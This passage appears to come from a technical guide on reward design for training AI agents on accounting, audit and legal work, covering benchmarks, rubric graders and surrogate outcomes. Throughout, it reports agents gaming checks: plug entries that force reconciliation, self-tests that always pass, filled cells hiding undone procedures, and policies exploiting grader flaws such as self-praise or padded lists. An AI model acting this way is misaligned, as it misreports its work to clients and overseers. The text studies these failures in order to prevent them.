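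The later-month check works only if an explanation for the difference eventually arrives. Suppose a supplier collected a $4,200 equipment deposit on April 28 and its invoice reaches the company in May. The program posts the deposit as an asset and reduces cash by $4,200. Leaving aside May's other transactions, the books that reported the difference now show $82,100 and agree with the bank. The books with the plug entry show $77,900, because the same payment has been subtracted from cash twice. This check takes a month in live work but only seconds in a practice file, once somebody has written the May documents. The program should post May's entries itself, since an agent closing May could hide the new difference with another plug entry.

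If these checks are added while ledger cash must still match the bank, one plug entry and three honest reports would all fail. Every advantage would then be zero, and the training program would have nothing to learn from. The reconciliation check must therefore also accept an exact difference that the agent has listed as unresolved. The rewards then become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages become −0.75 for the plug entry and +0.25 for each report. This exception should apply only where the records could not explain the difference, which the builder of a practice file knows in advance.

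Errors can also build up over successive closes. In Penrose's AccountingBench, the 2025 test that covered a year of closes, balances later differed from the human accountants' by more than 15%, or about $500,000, according to findings quoted by Public Accountant. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, then had difficulty correcting the mistakes. The strongest models would typically have passed a first-month check with a 1% tolerance, since their balances drifted only afterwards.

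Newer models still lose track of their own findings. On the 2026 benchmark APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues found that for 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model may identify a discrepancy, then omit or contradict it in the final entry. But these tasks stop at one month's close, so they don't show whether newer models would drift as badly over a year. Simulated businesses that run for months test this more directly.

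### Building practice files with known answers

Most of these checks are much stronger when the developer already knows the right answer. One way to get answers is to take a closed historical case and remove everything that arrived after a chosen date. For a March close finished on April 5, the developer would remove later invoices, reversals and audit adjustments, then use them to help write the answer key. Dates inside spreadsheets and file names such as "March after audit" can give the answer away, so the developer has to remove those too. A model may also have read about a well-known company during its original training.

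The historical answer needs checking because it records what the company did, which may have been wrong. This takes time even when the files are free. *Finch* draws on 15,000 files and 500,000 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and on material from other financial institutions. It used language models to find tasks in email threads and successive versions of spreadsheets, and experts verified the results. The 172 workflows took over 700 hours of expert work, or about four hours each.

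The alternative is to base the tasks on an invented company. In *FinBalance*, people wrote the business scenarios, accounting policies and tax rules, and a program combined them into documents and calculated the correct entries, so it can produce new files without an expert solving each one. A certified accountant reviewed 143 of the files and rejected none. But the documents are cleaner than real ones, with no missing pages or handwriting, so success on them may not carry over to a real office.

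Builders can also seed errors into a correct file, such as a duplicate invoice or a bank charge missing from the ledger. Since they know each error's location and size, a program can grade whether the agent found it. *AuditBench* combines real financial tables with invented transactions and asks models to name the accounting standard that each error violates. *FinBalance* has 23 kinds of contradiction that each make the file impossible to reconcile, so the correct response is to identify the problem and produce no balance sheet. The six models tested noticed a contradiction in 80% of attempts and named the right kind in 72%.

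If every training file contains an error, an agent can earn reward by always reporting one, so a good share of the files should be clean. The records should contain enough information to explain some differences but not others. Otherwise, the agent will learn to always resolve differences or always escalate them.

### FinancialAuditBench

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) uses invented companies on a larger scale. It contains six *engagements*, each an audit of one company for one period, averaging 179 files. In each task, an agent completes or reviews a *workpaper*, the spreadsheet in which an auditor records procedures, evidence and conclusions. These are auditors' tasks, but they involve many of the same records as a month-end close.

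The files had to agree with one another, since an event such as a sale may appear in an order, an invoice, a shipping log and a bank statement. The researchers therefore generated each company from a network of about 250 variables joined by 1,000 dependencies. In their simplified example, the industry determines the likely range of annual revenue and of payroll as a share of revenue. The program draws a value for each, then multiplies them to get annual payroll. It also rejects impossible companies, such as one with a negative month-end balance, and draws again.

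Some of the ranges came from confidential audits. Auditors could not always tell whether an invented figure was realistic, such as the share of raw material that a factory wastes, without looking at real files. The researchers extracted statistics from past engagements and added random noise under *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one client's file can change the published result. Their guarantee was

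probability of a result with the file ≤ *e*^3.65 × probability without it + 0.00001,

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. Since *e*^3.65 is about 38, this is a fairly loose limit in the worst case. The later stages used only these statistics, public information and general expertise. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the benchmark, including several rounds of correcting implausible documents and preparing the answers.

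Each workpaper has about ten scored checks, and an attempt passes only if it meets every check that applies. Usually a program finds the relevant row and column, even if the agent has added rows, and checks the value. If several layouts could be correct, a language model grades that part of the table. The checks skip anything affected by flaws in the invented files. Huang and colleagues warn that a workpaper that passes may still have errors in the parts the checks don't cover.

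Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the eleven models, meeting 95.8% of the criteria and passing 69.2% of attempts. The ranking depends partly on how long the models may reason. GPT-6 Astra passed 43.6% at the medium setting used for most models and 71.1% at its maximum. Averages across all eleven models varied widely by type of work:

| Workpaper | Attempts passing every check | Estimated time for an auditor |
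|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 94.5% | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68.2% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54.2% | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 16.9% | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 7.6% | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4.2% | 6–10 hours |

The repeated runs help show how useful such tests would be as a source of rewards. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 completion tasks in all eight runs and 6 in none, so if a trainer used this model and rewarded only full passes, the model could learn from only the other 19 tasks.

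Auditors who reviewed the failures found four recurring errors. Agents added information without following its effects, such as by entering figures in a column whose total should have excluded them. They stopped at the most obvious document, such as a shipping schedule that lacked necessary details found in the full shipping log. They relied on a client's own report of cash receipts instead of the bank statement. They also avoided leaving items open. When a procedure required transactions from after the year-end and the file had none, agents documented work on the current year's transactions instead of noting that they could not perform the procedure. Rewarding filled-in cells would strengthen this habit, much as the simple reconciliation check rewards plug entries.

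The benchmark also contains 45 review tasks, in which an agent corrects a workpaper completed by a randomly chosen model. These workpapers contain mistakes that agents actually make, which a builder inventing errors might not think of. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share of workpapers passing every check from 28.9% to 62.2%. All ten models tested improved the average score, but some individual workpapers scored lower after review.

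### The limits of checking final figures

A correct answer key can show that a figure is wrong, but most client work has no key. The remaining checks test whether the work is consistent with itself and with the records, so an agent that misunderstands the task can still pass them if its work is consistent. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 financial spreadsheets to build from scratch. A program compared their answers with an answer key, and the best agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above.

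The researchers then classified the causes of the wrong answers. For the 12 agents using Claude and GPT models, 85% of the wrong answers came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the eight agents using other models, the figures were 52% and 47%. As models improve, checks for broken formulas and faulty arithmetic will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

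In one task, seven agents reported a company's share capital balance, $933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash movement, $26.4 million. A check that the balance sheet balances would not detect this error. Other agents paid employees a full monthly salary twice a month, or compared a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it. A program can catch such errors only if somebody anticipated them or worked out the correct answer beforehand.

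Agents' own checks are weak evidence that their work is correct. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, a test that an average always passes. In another, Grok 4.6 wrote a master check that counted cells marked "FAIL" but ignored cells containing error codes, so it could display "OK" when a test had broken. The trainer should run checks that the agent can't edit, and give no reward for the agent's own checks until something independent has tested them.

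Correct figures can also come from a spreadsheet that nobody can safely reuse. Poeltl and colleagues graded 129 criteria. Fixed rules could settle only 20 of them, and a language model judged the rest. On a task with 130 questions, the one agent that answered them all had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in its formulas. Its spreadsheet broke when important inputs changed substantially, and it failed the task. When quality counted as well as accuracy, the top agent passed only 16% of the tasks, even with a few violations allowed. Partial credit was misleadingly generous, since an agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would generally have scored around 50%.

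## Grading professional judgement with expert rubrics

Automatic checks do not settle questions of judgement. Experts can answer them, but not for hundreds of thousands of attempts within weeks. Instead, experts write a rubric once for each task, listing what good work must contain and avoid. A language model, called the *grader*, then checks every attempt against the rubric.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of using rubrics as rewards to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that guided training with one fixed set of principles for every task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) scored each answer against criteria specific to its prompt and used the score as the reward. Most later work has taken the same approach.

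### Turning judgement into criteria

Experts asked to define good work in general tend to use words like "reasonable" and "well supported", which leave the grader to do the judging. They give more usable answers when asked why one piece of work is better than another. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, from the investment company Vanguard, builds a rubric this way for an agent that rewrites a user's question before a search. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions as 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the search found an answer. They explained each grade in terms of four qualities, which became the rubric's criteria: whether the rewrite kept what the user wanted to know, kept the important names and dates, made the question more specific, and was cleanly worded. Before training, the researchers compared the grader's scores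 with experts' grades to confirm that it ranked good rewrites above poor ones.

Experts also notice requirements they forgot to mention when they look at examples. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, had legal experts list what a sound answer to a Chinese legal question needs, then compare models' answers with reference answers to find faults missing from the list. The resulting criteria fall into three groups. Style covers wording and sentence structure. Element covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision the answer should address. Chain covers whether the reasoning steps are complete, correct, in order and free of repetition.

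*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires each rubric criterion to test a single point, contain the facts the grader needs, and not overlap with the others. "Sets a reasonable provision" fails the second requirement because the grader would already have to know what is reasonable.

Take a company whose April file shows that one customer owes $60,000, is 100 days late, and has written to say that it is closing half its shops. The agent has to write a memo proposing a provision and post the entry. The company's controller might write this rubric:

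| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The memo provides for at least half of the $60,000 owed by the customer that is closing shops | +5 |
| The memo bases its percentages for other overdue invoices on the company's own past losses | +3 |
| The memo states how much profit would fall if this customer paid nothing | +2 |
| The agent posts an entry with no supporting document or calculation | −5 |

"At least half" is a professional judgement, but the controller made it once, with the file open, so the grader only has to find the figure in the memo. However, the criterion fits only this file, so the next practice file needs its own. Contract rubrics have the same trade-off. "Proposes to exclude data breaches from the one-year cap" is easy to grade but applies to only one draft. A rubric could use "protects the client" for every draft, but that criterion is very hard to grade.

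Weights say how much one failing matters compared with another. Vanguard's experts gave 0.35 to keeping the user's intent, 0.25 each to names and specificity, and 0.15 to clean wording. The grader scores each quality from 0 to 2, so a rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 2 earns

0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.625.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues weight all criteria equally, which is defensible for their short lists of four or five essentials but can produce odd results on a longer list. In the law firm example from APEX-Accounting, equal weights gave 46% of the credit to an answer that missed the central error. A simple way to test weights is to have experts rank a few finished memos and check whether the rubric ranks them the same way. If it doesn't, the experts' ranking is probably the better guide, because people find it easier to compare two memos than to decide how many points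 a criterion is worth.

### From criteria to a reward

The grader reads the task, the attempt and the rubric, and returns true or false for each criterion with a short explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues grade against the whole rubric in one call. Their grader marks a negative criterion true if the fault it describes occurred, so "true" counts against the attempt. Their instructions include worked examples to prevent confusion about this.

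Under their instructions, if a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", an attempt needs only one of them. If a controller writes "checks the supporting records, including the customer's letter and payment history", a memo that ignores the payment history will therefore still get full credit on that criterion. Writing two separate criteria would avoid this.

The verdicts then go into a formula:

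reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / sum of all absolute weights.

The result always lies between 0 and 1. For the provision memo, the absolute weights sum to 15:

| Attempt | Positive criteria met | Negative criterion avoided | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the +2 item | 5 + 3 | 5 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| Meets all three but posts an unsupported entry | 5 + 3 + 2 | 0 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
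| Empty answer | 0 | 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

The last row shows a design fault. An agent that does nothing earns a third of the maximum reward for avoiding a mistake it had no chance to make. Each added prohibition raises the empty answer's score. With four −5 criteria instead of one, it would score 20/30, or 67%, which a developer who looked only at average scores might mistake for passable work.

Training that compares attempts within a group is partly protected, because adding the same constant to every attempt's reward does not change their advantages. But it can still favor an empty answer when the other attempts try and fail. Suppose three attempts meet only the +3 criterion and also post an unsupported entry, so each scores 3/15, or 0.20, while a fourth is empty and scores 0.33. The mean is 0.233, which gives the empty answer an advantage of +0.10 and the others −0.03 each, so the update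 makes the agent more likely to submit nothing.

To prevent this, a developer can require a minimum of real work before giving credit for avoided mistakes, which lowers the empty answer's score to 0. The three attempts with unsupported entries should also score 0, because any attempt with a plug entry fails under the definition of a successful close. The agent then learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning to stay silent. The second row of the table violates the same definition by giving the memo with the unsupported entry a score of 0.67. An honest memo that meets only the +3 criterion scores lower, at 8/15, or 0.53.

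Mahmoud and colleagues used only positive weights in the rubrics for their own experiments, so an empty answer earned nothing, but leaving out penalties had its own drawback.

### Results in law and finance

Cai and colleagues did not use rubric scores directly as rewards, because the rubric often gave the same score to answers of different quality. They had the rubric score answers from five small models, formed pairs of better and worse answers, and trained a separate reward model on the pairs for each group of criteria. These reward models then supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The researchers optimized Style, Element and Chain separately, so the last row of this table does not describe a single model that improved at everything:

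| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (%) | Chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Supervised training on example answers | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a simple rule | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the rubric-based reward models | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The simple rule checked the final answer for Element and Chain, and measured overlap with a reference text for Style. The rubric-based reward produced its clearest gain in Element, scoring six points higher than supervised training alone. Accuracy on financial calculations rose from 81.8% to 89.8% with the rubric-based reward, but fell to 75.8% with the rule that checked final answers. For Chain, the part closest to legal reasoning, the gain over supervised training was only 0.4 points, too small to support a strong conclusion.

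The Style reward also needs some caution. To build the pairs behind it, a program compared each answer's vocabulary, sentence lengths and stock phrases with those of real court judgments. An agent could probably raise such a reward by sounding more like a judge or, when reviewing contracts, more like a lawyer.

A general-purpose reward model outperformed the experts' rubric when Cai and colleagues used each method to pick the best of several models' answers. The rubric reached 60.3% on Element and 47.8% on Chain, while the general-purpose model, which had much more training data and no legal taxonomy, reached 68.0% and 50.2%. Reward models trained on the rubric's preferences reached 66.3% and 50.5%, closing most of the gap on Element and all of it on Chain. The rubric was therefore useful as a source of training data, but these figures give little reason to think it captured legal quality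 better than general preferences did. Covering more criteria clearly helped. A rubric that looked only at the parties to a case picked answers with the right prison sentence 7.6% of the time, compared with 33.1% for all four Element criteria together.

In finance the evidence is more indirect. The experiments in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* use Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, and no financial documents. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite the questions and counted how often an answer appeared in the top three search results:

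| Reward | Answer in top three | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded automatic score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded score plus expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The headline improvement of six points is measured against training with the hit-or-miss reward, which did worse than not rewriting the question. The gain over no rewriting is two points. The last column helps explain the rubric's contribution. Nearly all the extra variation within groups came from the graded automatic score, but that score alone did not improve on the original questions. The rubric added little variation but steered training toward better rewrites. Varying its share of the reward between 15% and 45% made little difference.

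Two graders that were not used in training and did not see the rubric also scored the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 instead of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to score well with the training grader. The method also needed only a hundred expert grades. That number may not be enough for a job as varied as contract review, since rewriting a search question is a narrow task that four criteria can cover reasonably well.

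### How far graders and experts agree

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field and got macro-F1 scores of around 80. The gap between these scores and the 97.1% agreement in APEX-Accounting is smaller than it looks because macro-F1 is a stricter measure. The F1 for a verdict such as "fail" combines the share of the grader's fails that experts also failed with the share of the experts' fails that the grader caught. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for passes and fails. If experts pass 90% of criteria, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 47.

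The three leading models in the study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 79.4 and 81.3. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, this is within the range of agreement between human experts on two professional benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench. One expert's labels therefore can't show whether a grader performs above that range. To find out, a developer would need several experts per criterion, or criteria that leave less room for disagreement. The second option seems promising, since independent experts rarely disagreed with the model answers in APEX-Accounting, where each criterion covers a single fact or judgement.

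The leading models agreed with one another much more often, each matching the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. Some of that agreement may reflect shared mistakes, so a panel of models can make verdicts look more certain than they are.

Agreement figures like these are measured on ordinary answers, and they understate a grader's errors once a policy trains against it. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had 80.2 and 80.1. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower, yet in training it gave about seven times as many wrongful credits. A grader's mistakes on ordinary answers are more or less random, but a policy in training produces more and more of the answers that trigger them.

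### How policies learn to please the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, once with each of these two graders. The three leading models supplied the reference grades. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected:

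| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, most of the new credit the policy received was undeserved. These figures are conservative, because credit counted as undeserved only if every reference model rejected it. In medicine, undeserved credit rose by about 25 points for policies with both 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem. On HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gain.

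In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the proxy gap, the difference between the training grader's score and a reference grade. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then tested it on separate prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader. Both scores rose until about step 240. The reference grade then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a run on science questions, the reference grade fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in that run, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the maximum length.

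The size of the gap depends on how strict the reference model is, so 44 points means little on its own. The widening is better evidence, because a reference model that was only stricter than the training grader would score the answers lower by a constant amount. The reference model's errors could still change as the answers change, and no expert checked these runs, but the placeholder lists make such errors an unlikely explanation here.

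Graders went wrong in a few recurring ways. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongful credits with the help of a language model:

- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A memo might discuss the customer's letter when the criterion also asked for its payment history.
- In 35%, the grader supplied something the answer had left out. A memo might list the overdue balance, and the grader might infer that the agent had judged whether the customer would pay it.
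- In 29%, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required point. A memo might explain doubtful debts in general and never deal with this customer.

The proportions were nearly the same for both graders and throughout training. Splitting compound criteria and asking for explicit figures should therefore help whichever grader a developer uses, though the study did not test this.

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which flaw in the reward the policy will find, or when, so in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against its rubric. Another checked the answer for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The reward was the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the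 feature was present. The proxy gap therefore equals half the share of answers that contain the feature, and reaches 0.5 when all of them do.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts with each feature in turn. The model learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. It began early for features that already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced them along with the good work. It began late for self-praise, which was at first more common in poor answers.

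This finding is a problem for an accounting agent because good memos often cite an accounting standard by number or end with a list of work performed. If the grader over-rewards either feature, the policy will probably learn to exploit this early in training, when it will look like improvement. Flaws that the policy learns to exploit later are a different problem, because a short pilot can miss them. A pilot run of 300 steps would not have revealed the self-praise flaw.

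A planted flaw could leave the model worse than it was before training. Training without a flaw raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise flaw lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without a flaw and fell to 23.7 with the self-praise flaw.

### Better graders, earlier stopping and changing rubrics

Paying for a better grader is the most direct remedy and has the largest measured effect. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B cut the share of undeserved new credit from as much as 65% to about a fifth. It costs more to run than GPT-4o-mini, and developers economize because the best graders are expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues put the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, which they considered affordable for occasional tests but not for every attempt. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, 15% to 28% of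 new credit was undeserved.

Since quality typically rises before it falls, a developer can also stop training near the peak. The training grader's own score can't be used to find the peak, because with a weak grader it keeps climbing to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a second grader. They have the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, and when it stops shrinking, training has stopped helping. In all four main runs, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the reference grades. However, the signal measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

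In the same experiment, the untrained model earned reference grades of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when given the criteria as instructions, higher than any trained policy achieved without seeing them. It makes sense to put general criteria, such as "state the basis of every accrual", in the agent's instructions before spending anything on training. This doesn't work for criteria that contain the answer, like the controller's "at least half of the $60,000".

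Training logs can also show when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the model has learned, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the training step at which it began. Its best version found all six planted flaws, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps from the reference. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, which is understandable because a self-congratulating answer can look harmless until many others do the same. Each run contained only one planted flaw, whereas real graders have many at once. The developer also still has to repair the reward.

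*Rubric Dropout* makes shortcuts less dependable. At each training step, a program removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria and scores all attempts at a task on those that remain. A habit that satisfies just one criterion then earns nothing on many steps, while an answer that is good in most respects still does well. In the Qwen3-8B runs, dropping about half the criteria changed the averages over steps 400 to 600 as follows:

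| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference grade | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Proxy gap (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Best reference grade during the run | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping at the right time mattered more, as the last row shows. On science questions, the ordinary run at its peak scored about ten points higher than the dropout run's average late in training. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't get regular reference grades and so can't locate the peak. It adds no calls to the grader. Removing similar criteria together improved the results a little further, but dropping 60% of the criteria did more harm than good. Nearly all the settings had only one training run, so differences of a point or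 two may be chance.

Professional rubrics further complicate dropout because some criteria must always count. In the provision example, the memo that misses only the +2 item beats the memo with the unsupported entry by 13/15 to 10/15. If a training step drops the −5 criterion, the scores become 8/10 and 10/10, respectively, and the update reinforces the unsupported entry. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria from dropout but have not tested this.

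### Criteria that nobody wrote down

All these remedies assume that a policy that actually satisfies the rubric does good work. Mahmoud and colleagues tested that assumption by having the three reference models compare the medical policy trained with the better grader against the original model. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

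On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by about a point, compared with more than two points for the policy trained with the weaker grader. Better grading reduced the harm, but quality still fell even though the grader was applying the rubric more or less correctly.

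The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or on leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of those for truth or omission fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims. This evidence is only correlational, as the researchers did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to see whether the effect would disappear. The reference models were also told to favour a short accurate answer over a long one with errors, which may have widened the margin, though most clients would want the same.

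The imbalance arises easily in contract review. An expert who writes a rubric for a supplier's draft will naturally list the clauses that a good review should flag, and an agent can then earn full marks by flagging every clause in the contract. Under the definition of success given earlier, a review fails if it buries its serious points under dozens of harmless ones, but this affects training only if someone adds a criterion for it. Experts can add criteria for the faults they foresee, but they can't list every way a memo might mislead.

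*Rubric Armor* presents a method for finding missing rubric criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds. In one example, the first rubric checked only that the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so it missed an answer that named Paris but put it in Asia.

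An agent could exploit the provision rubric with a memo that counts part of the same loss twice. The memo provides $30,000 for the customer that is closing its shops, then applies the general percentages to all overdue invoices, including that customer's. It still earns 15/15 because it meets all three positive criteria and supports the entry with a calculation. Adding a criterion that requires the memo to leave this customer out of the general calculation would fix this.

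Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. The rubrics did so in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, barely better than no repair. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from sharper criteria rather than longer lists.

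The repaired rubrics improved training, but often only slightly. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 general chat queries, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a test that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, with the best competitor at 22.8%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, with the best competitor at 42.2%. The advantage held after correcting for length and style, which is indirect evidence that the models padded their answers less. Tracking a reference grade throughout training would show more clearly whether the models exploited these rubrics less.

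The models' knowledge also limits the method, which finds only defects that the attacker can generate and the confirming model can recognize. Unless the task mentions the company's bank loan, for example, both models will probably miss that a provision $2,000 higher would break the loan's terms. If the confirming model is wrong, the repair may penalize good work. An accountant or lawyer could confirm the defects instead, since there are at most seven bad answers to read per rubric.

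Some faults will still appear only after training has changed the agent's habits. Experts who review a sample of its work are the most likely to spot them, provided that some of them read the case file before they see the rubric. Reviewers who start with the rubric will tend to check what it lists, and may miss a problem it omits, such as a nine-page memo that should have been shorter.

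## Predicting the late outcome from early signs

Experts who write a rubric have to guess which faults will cause trouble years later. Old files can replace some of that guesswork because the firm already knows how they ended. A developer can find out which early signs in those files preceded corrections and disputes, then score new work by whether it shows the same signs. An early measurement that stands in for a late outcome is called a *surrogate*. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, for example when they measure tumour size to judge whether a cancer drug prolongs life.

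Suppose an accounting firm has 1,000 old month-end closes that year-end auditors have since examined. In half of them, every accrual and unusual entry has a note explaining its basis:

| Old closes | Number | Later adjusted by auditors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Poorly documented | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The firm now tries an agent that writes a note for every such entry. If the pattern in the old files holds, auditors will adjust 2% of its closes instead of 6%. The forecast can also serve as a reward. If the reward is 1 minus the predicted chance of an adjustment, a documented attempt gets 0.98 and an undocumented one gets 0.90. A program can calculate this reward in seconds for every attempt at a close.

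Whether 2% is right depends on why the documented closes did better. Writing down the basis of an accrual may make an accountant notice that it is wrong, and an agent that works the same way might well reach 2%. But perhaps careful accountants write more notes and make fewer mistakes. In that case, if the agent pastes "estimated in line with company policy" beside every entry but its figures are no better than the firm's old ones, auditors will still adjust 6% of its closes. The old files would look the same under either explanation, so improving the statistical fit can't show which is true.

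### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what it lets researchers conclude. A valid test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. His working condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the failure rate no longer depends on the treatment:

λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*))

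Here λ is the rate at which patients die or fall ill at time *t*, *S*(*t*) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. Prentice also required the surrogate to help predict the outcome. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the condition is hard to verify and matches his definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether auditors adjust a close.

For an agent, *x* is the policy that did the work. Among closes with the same early measurements, the share that auditors adjust must be the same whichever policy prepared them. The pasted notes break this condition, because auditors adjust 2% of the documented closes that the firm's accountants prepared but 6% of those the agent prepared.

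Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, which act through a different mechanism. Similarly, documentation might be a reasonable surrogate for comparing two teams of accountants but a poor one for comparing either team with an agent.

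### The surrogate index

One measurement rarely carries the whole effect of a change in how people work. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. Applied to professional files, their method has four steps:

1. For each old file, record the features known before the work began (*X*), the early measurements (*S*) and the late outcome (*Y*). Nobody needs to have recorded which method or policy produced the file.
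2. Fit the expected late outcome given the other two: μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]. This function is the surrogate index.
3. Assign new files at random to the old policy or the new one, and take the early measurements.
4. Apply μ to every new file and average the predictions for each policy. The difference between the averages is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

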